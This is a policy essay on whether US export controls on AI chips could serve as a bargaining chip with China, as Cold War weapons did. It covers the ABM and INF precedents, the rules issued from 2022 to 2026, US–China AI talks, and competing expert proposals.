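# Why AI chip export controls differ from Cold War weapons programs as bargaining chips with China

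## How weapons programs served as bargaining chips, and what chip export controls do

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to AI chips, the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Export controls forbid companies to send listed goods, software or services to certain buyers without a government license. Washington adopted these controls to hold back China's military and its most advanced computing. Some analysts now propose that the United States loosen them in exchange for Chinese commitments on the risks of AI.

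The idea of using AI chip export controls as a bargaining chip with China has a Cold War model. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States several times funded or deployed a weapon and then offered to limit it if the Soviet Union accepted limits too. Many officials who took part credit the weapons with bringing about the treaties that followed.

### The logic of a bargaining chip

A bargaining chip is something a state holds or threatens to acquire mainly so that it can give it up for a concession. In arms control the logic runs in four steps:

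1. A state funds a weapon or starts to deploy it.
2. The rival fears the weapon and doubts that it can cancel the effect by building more of its own.
3. The first state offers to limit the weapon if the rival limits something in return.
4. Both sides give something up.

A weapons program used as a bargaining chip must look like one the state means to finish, or the rival has no reason to offer concessions for its removal. Yet the state must also be willing to give it up, and the two requirements are in tension. Amy Woolf's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (2020) describes this tension in explanations of the 1972 treaty on missile defense. Some credit America's commitment to building a defense and others its willingness to trade the defense away, and one program can hardly have shown both.

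David Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, adds that a rival government will not agree to limits if it expects to win an arms race or catch up in one. In 1967 the United States, which was well ahead in nuclear weapons, proposed that both sides freeze their arsenals. The Soviet Union was catching up and refused. By the early 1980s Moscow had the larger arsenal and liked the idea of a freeze, but the Reagan administration, which was building up its own arsenal, opposed it. Cooper interprets China's current refusal to hold nuclear talks the same way. A Chinese embassy spokesman said in 2023 that China's forces were still far from the American and Russian level and that the time for negotiations had not come.

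Two weapons programs supply most of the argument on either side.

In March 1969, President Richard Nixon's administration proposed Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles at a dozen sites across the country. That August the Senate split 50–50 over its funding, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor. A year later the administration was telling senators that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip in its arms talks with Moscow. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) recounts that American negotiators had by then proposed limiting each country to one or two sites, and that the Soviets had accepted the principle at once. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites, with up to 100 launchers at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site.

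In 1976 the Soviet Union began fielding the SS-20, a missile that could hit Western Europe from Soviet soil. NATO had no comparable missile in Western Europe. In December 1979 it responded by announcing that it would station almost 600 new American missiles in Europe, a mix of Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles, but only from 1983, to leave time for a treaty. The Soviets walked out of the treaty talks when the first missiles arrived. They came back in 1985, and on December 8, 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,750, and each country had inspectors at the other's sites.

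### Did the weapons produce the treaties?

Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, wants the United States to use weapons programs as bargaining chips again. He argues that for more than a decade it has asked Russia and China for talks while replacing old nuclear weapons without adding new ones, so neither country has any reason to agree. He would put 25 to 50 more warheads on existing missiles and develop some new systems, while proposing a treaty that sets equal limits for all three countries.

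Cooper's evidence is partly the order of events. The United States moved to close a gap, and Moscow then agreed to negotiate about it. This happened with missile defense and intermediate-range missiles, and Cooper sees the same pattern in START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The rest of his evidence is testimony, including that of an official who worked on the INF negotiations and told him that the deployments were "absolutely essential." People who spent years on a policy may be inclined to think it worked, and Cooper calls the case circumstantial.

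Woolf, who was a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, does not deny that spending sometimes came first. Her complaint is about method: people start from a successful treaty, look backward for money that Congress had voted some years earlier, and call the money the cause. The cases look weaker when she goes through them in order. Soviet leaders probably knew how thin Safeguard's support was, and may have wanted limits anyway because they had their own doubts about the cost and feasibility of missile defense. The immediate effect of the Pershing II deployment was a Soviet walkout. START made no progress while American defense budgets were rising, and took nine years. President Reagan defended the MX, a large new American missile, as a bargaining chip, yet in her account START did not restrain it. (Cooper disagrees on the facts here: he says that START led the United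 States to curtail MX production and to cancel a version that would have moved by rail.)

Woolf credits much of the INF Treaty to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and wanted to relieve his country of the burden of the arms race. Cooper replies that the Soviets had agreed to resume talks in January 1985, before Gorbachev took power, and that Gorbachev cannot explain a treaty signed in 1972. Both points are correct, but the first shows only that the Soviets returned to negotiations without him. The concessions that produced the treaty, above all Soviet acceptance of a complete ban, came between October 1986 and the middle of 1987, when Gorbachev was in charge. It's quite possible that the missiles brought about the talks but their outcome depended on Gorbachev.

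Maurer's history of the ABM talks further complicates the causal story. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted all twelve Safeguard sites, but he accepted low limits in the fall of 1969 because Congress looked unlikely to pay for more than two, and a treaty would at least hold the Soviets to the same number. When the Senate later seemed more generous, the Defense Department tried to get out of its own offer and asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. So the United States mostly traded away something it was not going to build. That was a very good bargain if Moscow expected the other ten sites to be built, but if Moscow had followed the Senate votes, it probably agreed for reasons of its own. We can't find out which, because the negotiation can't be rerun without Safeguard.

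Woolf's last case concerns what happens after a deal. In January 1993 Russia, short of money and politically weak, signed START II and agreed to give up its heaviest missile, the SS-18, a concession the United States had sought for twenty years. But the treaty never entered into force. Russia withdrew in 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty, and kept its SS-18s.

The bargaining-chip model is therefore disputed even for Cold War weapons. At most, the record seems to show that a weapon the rival fears can help persuade that rival to negotiate. Nobody has shown that such a weapon determines what the rival agrees to, or for how long. Export controls should be judged by the same fairly modest standard, which is whether they can help persuade China to negotiate.

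### What the export controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under a law of 2018, the Export Control Reform Act. For AI, three kinds of goods matter most:

- AI chips above set levels of computing performance.
- The machines that factories use to make advanced chips, together with their parts and software. BIS also restricts the help that American engineers may give to such factories in China.
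- High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without it a modern AI chip would spend much of its time waiting.

BIS also claims authority over many goods from other countries, because almost every advanced chip depends on American software or tools at some stage. An American rule can therefore apply to an AI chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces.

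The United States has expanded the controls several times to close gaps. The first rules, of October 7, 2022, covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then sold China versions with slower data links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-link test and set its limits by computing performance alone, including performance for a given area of chip, which brought the new versions under the controls. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and required companies to get a license to sell listed goods to 140 more organizations, most of them Chinese. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing for AI chips to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

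In January 2026 the administration loosened its export controls by starting to review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. In November 2026 it tightened the rules on remote access, the renting of computing power in data centers abroad.

An export control is an unusual bargaining chip because giving it up supplies the other side with a useful good. A country can give up a missile by destroying it while inspectors watch. A chip control stops a Chinese company from buying something it otherwise would have bought, so the United States gives it up by allowing the sale, whether through a license, a quota, a suspension or repeal. Under the ABM and INF treaties, each country limited its own weapons and faced fewer weapons of the same kind in return. A trade of AI chips for safety commitments would give China more computing power in exchange for a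 promise about its conduct.

The United States also did not adopt the controls in order to trade them. Three weeks before the first rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. But a state can later decide to trade something it acquired for other reasons. A strict reading of the definition would disqualify the controls as a bargaining chip, but it would also disqualify the Pershing II, since NATO said in 1979 that it needed new missiles in Europe even if Moscow limited the SS-20. The harder question is whether the United States has shown any sign of wanting to trade the controls.

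### US–China talks on AI, 2024–2026

The two governments have held talks on AI since 2024, and the controls have hung over all of them.

- On May 14, 2024, officials met in Geneva for the first government-to-government talks devoted to AI. They issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The controls thus came up as a grievance, and nobody offered to trade them.

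- On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no means of checking. On technology restrictions each leader restated a known position.

- In May 2026 President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing. The summit led to a Board of Trade, a standing forum for tariff questions. China's Commerce Ministry had spent the preceding days attacking a bill in the US Congress that would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Yet according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said afterward that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." Shortly after the leaders met, Washington cleared sales of the H200 to several Chinese companies.

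- From September 23 to 25, 2026, Xi visited Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the results from the Chinese side, down to two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The seventh item is a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. None of the eight mentions chip controls, though American and Chinese officials were to go on discussing licenses for technology transfer, according to an Al Jazeera report, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The White House did not define an "incident," as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out.

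- On November 19, 2026, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions." Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed unresolved, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported. Bessent did say that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the best AI chip China could buy under license, but did not say whether the leaders had discussed it.

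Neither government publicly offered to exchange relief for a commitment on AI in any of these five rounds. Washington changed the controls within days of a summit twice in 2026, loosening them after the Beijing summit and tightening them just before the Shenzhen summit. Neither change came with an announced Chinese commitment on AI. In an interview carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the two countries' competition.

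Some evidence suggests that China would value relief from export controls, or at least an end to new ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" is very important for Beijing. It is much less clear what the United States would ask for in return. In the Cold War model, the state with the bargaining chip wants limits and must induce its rival to accept them. But in Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had warned in September that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance." A call for cooperation is easy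 to make and doesn't show that China would accept limits that constrained it. Al Jazeera reported in September that both leaders had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development.

### Where the comparison may fail

Suppose that a future administration did want to make the trade. Export controls would still differ from Safeguard and the Pershing II in five ways that bear on whether it could work:

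- No Soviet factory could make a Pershing II in West Germany disappear, but each AI chip that Chinese firms build for themselves lowers the value of the ones that the United States withholds.
- The Soviet Union had to live with American missiles whether it liked them or not, while China can simply decline to buy the AI chips that the United States offers.
- The United States owned the missiles that it scrapped, but its controls on chipmaking equipment lose much of their force unless allied governments, chiefly those of the Netherlands and Japan, maintain similar rules.
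- American soldiers had charge of the missiles, whereas private companies carry out export controls and often lose sales by doing so.
- A destroyed missile takes years and a vote of Congress to replace, while a president can reimpose an export control within days of lifting it, which gives China reason to doubt any promise of relief.

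## Three arguments against trading chip controls for AI cooperation

Many American specialists oppose trading chip controls for AI cooperation. Some think the controls are worth more than any promise China would make in return. Others want to talk to China about AI risk but expect that bringing up chips would undermine the talks. A few think China no longer wants what the United States would offer. Two of these reasons are hard to reconcile.

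### Pressure before agreement

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, makes the fullest case for tightening the controls and refusing to discuss them. McGuire handled US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, and before that he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He wrote just before the Beijing summit of May 2026. The argument runs as follows:

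1. China's government worries more about falling further behind the United States in AI than about the dangers of AI itself, such as a terrorist using a model to develop a biological weapon.
2. It believes it can catch up. McGuire put China eight months behind.
3. A government that expects to catch up will not accept limits that would stop it. If it did sign something, nobody could verify that it complied.
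4. If the gap were wide and growing, Beijing would see American AI as a threat to its security and would want limits on it. It would also expect superior American models to catch any cheating, and would fear the punishment.
5. Tighter export controls can widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, because computing power is the most important input to AI and Chinese firms still depend on American supplies of it.

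The conclusion is that Washington should close every loophole in the controls. In the meantime, it may talk to China only about AI safety and should not expect an agreement soon.

McGuire supports the third premise with China's record on arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders have also never lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. By McGuire's account, American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before that crisis, but within nine months of it they had agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He thinks it would be irresponsible for Washington either to wait for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing in the same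 way or to let China catch up and hope for the best.

Much of this is Cold War doctrine, and the third premise is Cooper's point about rivals who expect to catch up. But NATO paired its new missiles with an offer to limit them. McGuire leaves out the offer and would keep the chip controls whatever China did, so the controls alone would give China no reason to behave differently. The pressure would have to come from Chinese fear of American AI. If that worked, the United States might accept "modest constraints" on its own AI. Such a deal would resemble the ABM Treaty more than a deal to lift chip controls would.

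The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least evidence behind it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) starts from nearly the opposite view. It holds that China will not agree to a deal on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI models, if the deal puts China permanently in second place. China's refusal to hold nuclear talks while it is behind supports this view. McGuire could reply that China expects to catch up in warheads, and that a growing gap in AI would be different. He may be right, but the Cold War case closest to his plan is START II, which Russia signed when it was weak and later abandoned, and this suggests that a government can sign under pressure and then wait for its position to improve.

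Anthropic's *2028*, a memo from May 2026, defends tighter controls on somewhat different grounds. (Anthropic develops the Claude models and would gain if its Chinese competitors fell behind.) The memo describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are almost level, companies in both countries feel pressure to release new models without proper safety work, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. On this argument, a long lead would make AI safer even if China never agreed to anything.

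To get that lead, Anthropic wants Washington to act against smuggling and Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centers, and to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants measures against what it calls distillation attacks, in which Chinese developers collect the answers of American models in bulk and train their own models on them. In the memo, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and argues that they are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. It also says that a commanding lead would give Washington leverage to "incentivize cooperation" from Beijing on AI governance, but does not specify the incentive.

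Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since connected the controls to a slowdown at home. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Leading AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the last step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls."

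The two halves of that sentence are more compatible than they may seem. Amodei wants American companies to slow down without giving up the country's lead, and he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. If only the Americans slow down, the lead shrinks. Controls that hold Chinese companies back give the Americans more time to spend on safety. McGuire values the lead mainly as a way to get China to sign an agreement, but for Amodei it also lets American companies slow down without falling behind if China signs nothing. In exchange for relief from the controls, China would therefore have to slow its own AI by at least as much as the extra chips sped it up.

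Keeping pressure on China also has strong political support, and a president who offered relief would face opposition from both parties. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in May that he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is, according to the news site Domino Theory. He did not say how much the controls contributed to that lead, and his administration had started to allow H200 sales. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records the opening statement of Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, who accused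 Huang and his friends in the administration of selling out.

### Separate tracks

Other opponents of the trade expect more from talks with China. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the phrase "chips for safety" for a deal in which the United States eases its controls on AI chips and China commits to stronger safety measures. He says Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He considers a grand bargain to end the competition over AI "neither realistic nor desirable."

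Singer doesn't say what is wrong with trading chips for safety, but the rest of his piece suggests that the United States should not have to make concessions to get China's cooperation. Criminals or terrorists can misuse a Chinese model anywhere, including in China, so Beijing has its own reasons to test its models. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said that their results were similar to his company's. Both governments want to prevent such harm but need to know how, so Singer would start by sharing testing methods such as red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the flaw before release. He would keep some things secret, including specialist knowledge in fields like biology that could itself raise the risk.

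MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, take the bargaining out altogether. Each government would tell the other how it assesses and reduces a short list of dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- the use of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- errors by AI systems that could cripple critical infrastructure.

Neither government's actions would depend on a promise from the other. The model for this proposal is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In its account, Biden and Xi each already thought it wise to keep humans in control of those weapons, and negotiated only when and where to say so. The proposal specifically rules out letting China have more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It would leave any discussion of export controls to separate talks. MacCarthy,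 in *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, would begin talks without expecting any agreement.

The separation is meant to apply to Washington as well. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, for instance by pressing China to give up open-source models. Beijing would see that as a backdoor attempt to make its companies less competitive.

Much of the case for keeping chip controls out of AI talks rests on the May 2024 meeting in Geneva. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls. McGuire concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. Singer concludes that the two sides had come to discuss different things, and MacCarthy and Schonander mostly blame the choice of delegates. A supporter of the trade could conclude instead that China wanted relief from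 the controls and nobody asked what it would offer in return.

An exchange of testing methods has an advantage over a deal in that it needs no inspectors, because neither side has made a promise it could break. But the lack of promises also limits what the exchange can achieve. A government may well test its models for bioweapons knowledge out of self-interest. It is much less likely to slow its AI companies down while its rival keeps going, because slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage. That is why governments would bargain over pacing. Keeping chip controls and AI cooperation on separate tracks could produce the forms of cooperation that require little sacrifice, such as sharing testing methods, without any progress on those that require more, such as pacing.

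The results so far fit that expectation. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum et al., 2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, before Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington, co-author Kevin Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks. He reasoned that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party and that it defines risk accordingly. The summit's outcome roughly matched his forecast.

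### Little left to sell

The last argument is that China has moved toward making its own chips and no longer wants to depend on American ones. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, and Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a June commentary, both make this argument. The commentary traces the shift to 2019, when the United States cut off the telecommunications company Huawei from American technology. Four years later Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made by a Chinese factory. The 2022 controls put China's whole AI industry in a similar position, and it responded similarly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, optimized its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips.

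Washington also changed its policy repeatedly. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the controls and sold hundreds of thousands in China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped the sales, and in July it said it would allow them again. Brookings argues that Chinese officials concluded from this that the United States might cut off any chip their companies came to rely on. They would rather accept somewhat weaker AI models now and have a world-class chip industry later. If so, relief from the controls is worth little to Beijing. Its refusal to let Chinese companies buy the H200 also suggests this.

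Triolo, quoted by Brookings, adds that large purchases of the H200 "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and make China dependent again on technology that Washington has repeatedly shown it is willing to restrict. Beijing might therefore see an offer of chips as a trap. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were absent from the May summit partly because China felt less urgency about getting relief.

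Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the senators in writing that America does best when the world's AI runs on American technology, provided that Americans get the most advanced chips first and can get more of them than anyone else. On that principle, every customer who switches to Huawei is a loss, and withholding chips during negotiations over a safety promise would add to the losses. Huang has a commercial interest in this view, since Nvidia would profit from the sales. In the statement, however, he did not ask for looser controls, and he said that Nvidia's job was to comply with whatever the government decided.

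Tarun Chhabra, who led the White House side of the American team in Geneva, doubts that the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he describes a pattern across many industries in which China buys a technology until it can make it, then pushes out the American supplier, then goes after the world market. He thinks this would have happened with AI chips even without the controls. The right comparison is therefore with a China that had American chips as well as its own talent and energy, which would make the race much tighter. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its main industrial plan and its national chip fund years before the controls.

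The Brookings commentary contains some evidence for Chhabra's side. It cites China's payments market as an example of Beijing's patience. In the early 2000s, China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market while a Chinese network, UnionPay, grew strong enough to compete with them, and it did so without being provoked by American export controls. Most likely, Beijing always wanted its own chip industry, and the controls helped by pushing reluctant Chinese companies to buy at home. The cause hardly matters for bargaining, because if Beijing doesn't want the chips, the United States gains nothing by offering to relax the controls.

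It's less clear that demand has gone. Brookings concedes that Chinese AI developers would be delighted to have more American chips, but it considers the reported evasion of the controls marginal. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Anthropic cites federal charges against three people over the diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion, which is hard to call marginal if the charges hold up. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge," and dismissed the worry that imports would slow self-sufficiency. Chinese companies evidently still want the chips, but Washington would be negotiating with their government, which may not want them.

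### Does tightening make safety talks harder?

Triolo also objects to Anthropic's memo, which recommends that the United States deny China more computing power while seeking deeper engagement on safety. He says the memo never explains why that engagement would survive the dispute. In a passage that Domino Theory quotes, he predicts that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes, illicit copying and authoritarian ambition will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier."

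MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire's answer that even an escalation of the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety." In his wider argument, Beijing is not going to negotiate in good faith anyway, so harsher controls would do little to make it less willing to do so.

Two episodes in the fall of 2026 offer a rough test of whether disputes over chip controls prevent cooperation on AI. In his first essay on pacing, published in September, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Beijing called his plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Less than two weeks later, the Washington summit still produced the AI dialogue. In November, the new rules on remote access did not prevent the understanding on military AI in Shenzhen.

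So neither a hostile essay nor a new restriction stopped the two governments from talking, which is all McGuire claims in reply. But the agreements they reached put no known limit on Chinese AI development, and Beijing could sign agreements like these almost regardless of its relations with Washington. Triolo's warning was about technical dialogue, which depends on specialists speaking frankly to one another, and it's too early to know whether they will.

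The return to talks in May 2026 is just as hard to interpret. It promised to end a two-year freeze, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. MacCarthy and Schonander see the turning point in Anthropic's April announcement that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. McGuire could argue that an American lead brought Beijing to the table, while Triolo could point out that Washington had eased its chip controls a few months earlier. Both the announcement and the easing came before the talks, so this one case can't separate their effects.

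### The facts in dispute

McGuire and Triolo can't both be right about what relief is worth. McGuire opposes giving China chips because it needs them so badly. On Triolo's account, Beijing has good reason not to want them. If McGuire is right, relief would be a valuable thing to offer, and the objection is that it would be dangerous. If Triolo is right, relief is fairly harmless but buys almost nothing. Someone who cites both as reasons against the trade has to explain how the same chips can be decisive for Chinese AI and of no interest to China. (It's possible, if Beijing is sacrificing its AI companies to its chip companies, but then a better offer might change its mind.)

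Whether to trade chip controls for AI cooperation depends first on how long China will need American chips. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, while Brookings describes Chinese authorities as confident that their chipmakers will soon catch up.

How long the American lead has to last also matters. Anthropic expects AI that transforms the economy and the military balance to arrive by 2028. If it does, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will come too late to matter. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes this assumption, noting that Amodei earlier gave the date as 2026 or 2027. A slip of a year or so is a weak objection, especially as Amodei reported in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. Still, if the competition runs well into the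 2030s, the harm from having hastened a rival chip industry will be much larger.

The case for separate tracks depends on whether China fears extreme risks enough to act on them without getting something in return. The Shanghai tests support Singer's view that it does. Anthropic counters that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures describe companies, and Beijing could order them to do better. If it doesn't, the United States will have to offer it something, frighten it into acting, or go without its cooperation.

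## Two proposals to use chip controls as a bargaining chip

In 2026, Sebastian Mallaby proposed offering China relief from the chip controls in return for an agreement on AI safety. The same year, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed threatening China with restrictions on its computing power unless it agreed to slow its AI development along with the United States.

### Relief in return for a non-proliferation agreement

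Mallaby, a journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls at first. In 2026 he spent eight days in China promoting a book about DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis, and came home with doubts about them. Shortly before the Beijing summit in May, he told The Wire China that he would not give up the controls unilaterally, but that if a safety agreement required a "sweetener," loosening them would be "a trade worth considering."

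He starts from the claim that the controls have failed to keep China from getting powerful AI. He put Chinese models about six months behind American ones and said that the American lead had shrunk under both Biden and Trump. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar point about DeepSeek. The controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but DeepSeek got around the shortage with better memory management and synthetic data.

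In *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith objected that the controls were only ever meant to slow China down. Mallaby accepted this but doubted that a six-month delay mattered much, since a government planning to use AI in a war over Taiwan could wait until it had nearly caught up. He conceded that six months might matter a lot for cyberattacks. If the United States gets a model like Mythos six months before China has anything comparable, it may have time to repair its own systems.

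Mallaby's second premise is that Chinese experts take the risks of AI seriously. In about 30 conversations on the trip, people kept raising safety unprompted. He admits this is thin evidence. People who turn out for a book about an AI pioneer with safety worries don't represent the Chinese government, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a less encouraging conversation in Beijing. An American visitor brought up the nuclear coordination that Washington and Moscow built after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

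The third premise is that criminals and terrorists are more likely than China to do serious harm with AI. During the Cold War, deterrence dealt with the Soviet Union, while a separate non-proliferation system tried to keep nuclear weapons away from everyone else. Mallaby wants a similar non-proliferation system for AI. His main worry is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't cut them off. When hackers used Claude in a cyberattack in Mexico, Anthropic shut off their access, which it couldn't have done if they had been running an open-weight model.

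Goldsmith summed up the exchange as "We give you chips, and you shut down your open-weight models." Under Mallaby's version, both governments would review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. They would also track the large groups of AI chips that developers use to train them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material.

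Other countries would then get a deal like the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave states access to civilian nuclear power if they did not build weapons. They could have advanced AI and adapt it to their own languages and cultures if they released no dangerous open-weight models and let others monitor their computing. Mallaby thinks the United States and China could impose these terms together, because no third country can build a complete AI industry without one of them.

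The non-proliferation model differs from the mutual limits of the ABM and INF treaties. China would have to restrict its own companies, but the larger purpose is to enlist it as an enforcer, and the United States would offer relief from the chip controls in return. The trade makes sense if China gains more from the relief than the United States loses. Mallaby believes it would, because in his view the controls gain America only a few months, while China sees them as an "act of aggression" that has badly disrupted some of its most important companies.

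The United States might also be making concessions for something China was going to do anyway. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that he wasn't sure how much longer it could keep its models open. The Wire China's interviewer asked why the two governments would then need safety talks. Mallaby answered that Beijing might ban a dangerous model at home but still let Chinese companies release it abroad, where it would mostly destabilize Western networks. On this view, a Chinese commitment is valuable only if it covers foreign users.

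### The debate with McGuire

Mallaby argued the case with his colleague Chris McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Mallaby said that in 2022 the Biden administration could either treat China as the main danger and withhold chips, or treat terrorists and rogue states as the main danger and ask China to help contain them. He said that by choosing to withhold chips, the administration gave up the option of seeking China's help.

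McGuire said that officials had considered joint management and rejected it because they thought a world with a large American lead would be much safer and did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. He also denied that Washington needed to make concessions to get China's cooperation, since no government wants an AI model in circulation that helps people make biological weapons. In the middle of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union quietly cooperated on permissive action links, coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon.

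That example works best when the same accident would hurt both governments. A stolen Soviet warhead was a danger to both Moscow and Washington. Open-weight models are different if Mallaby is right that Beijing might tolerate the damage they do abroad. China's leading AI companies also release open-weight models, so a ban would require them to change how they do business, and Beijing might reasonably want something in return.

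McGuire's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that China would have little reason to keep its side of the bargain if American chips helped it to catch up or pull ahead. China has more energy, data and people than the United States, and it may be quicker at putting AI to use. Mallaby answered in The Wire China that Nikita Khrushchev was not trustworthy either. Khrushchev stationed missiles in Cuba, but Washington still made agreements with Moscow. Those agreements, however, did not require the United States to supply the Soviet Union with the technology in dispute.

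Mallaby and McGuire both consider open-weight models dangerous. Mallaby pointed out that an American ban would achieve little if Chinese companies kept publishing good ones. Because the best open-weight models come from China, McGuire would instead limit them by limiting China's AI. Mallaby called this the stick and asked about a carrot.

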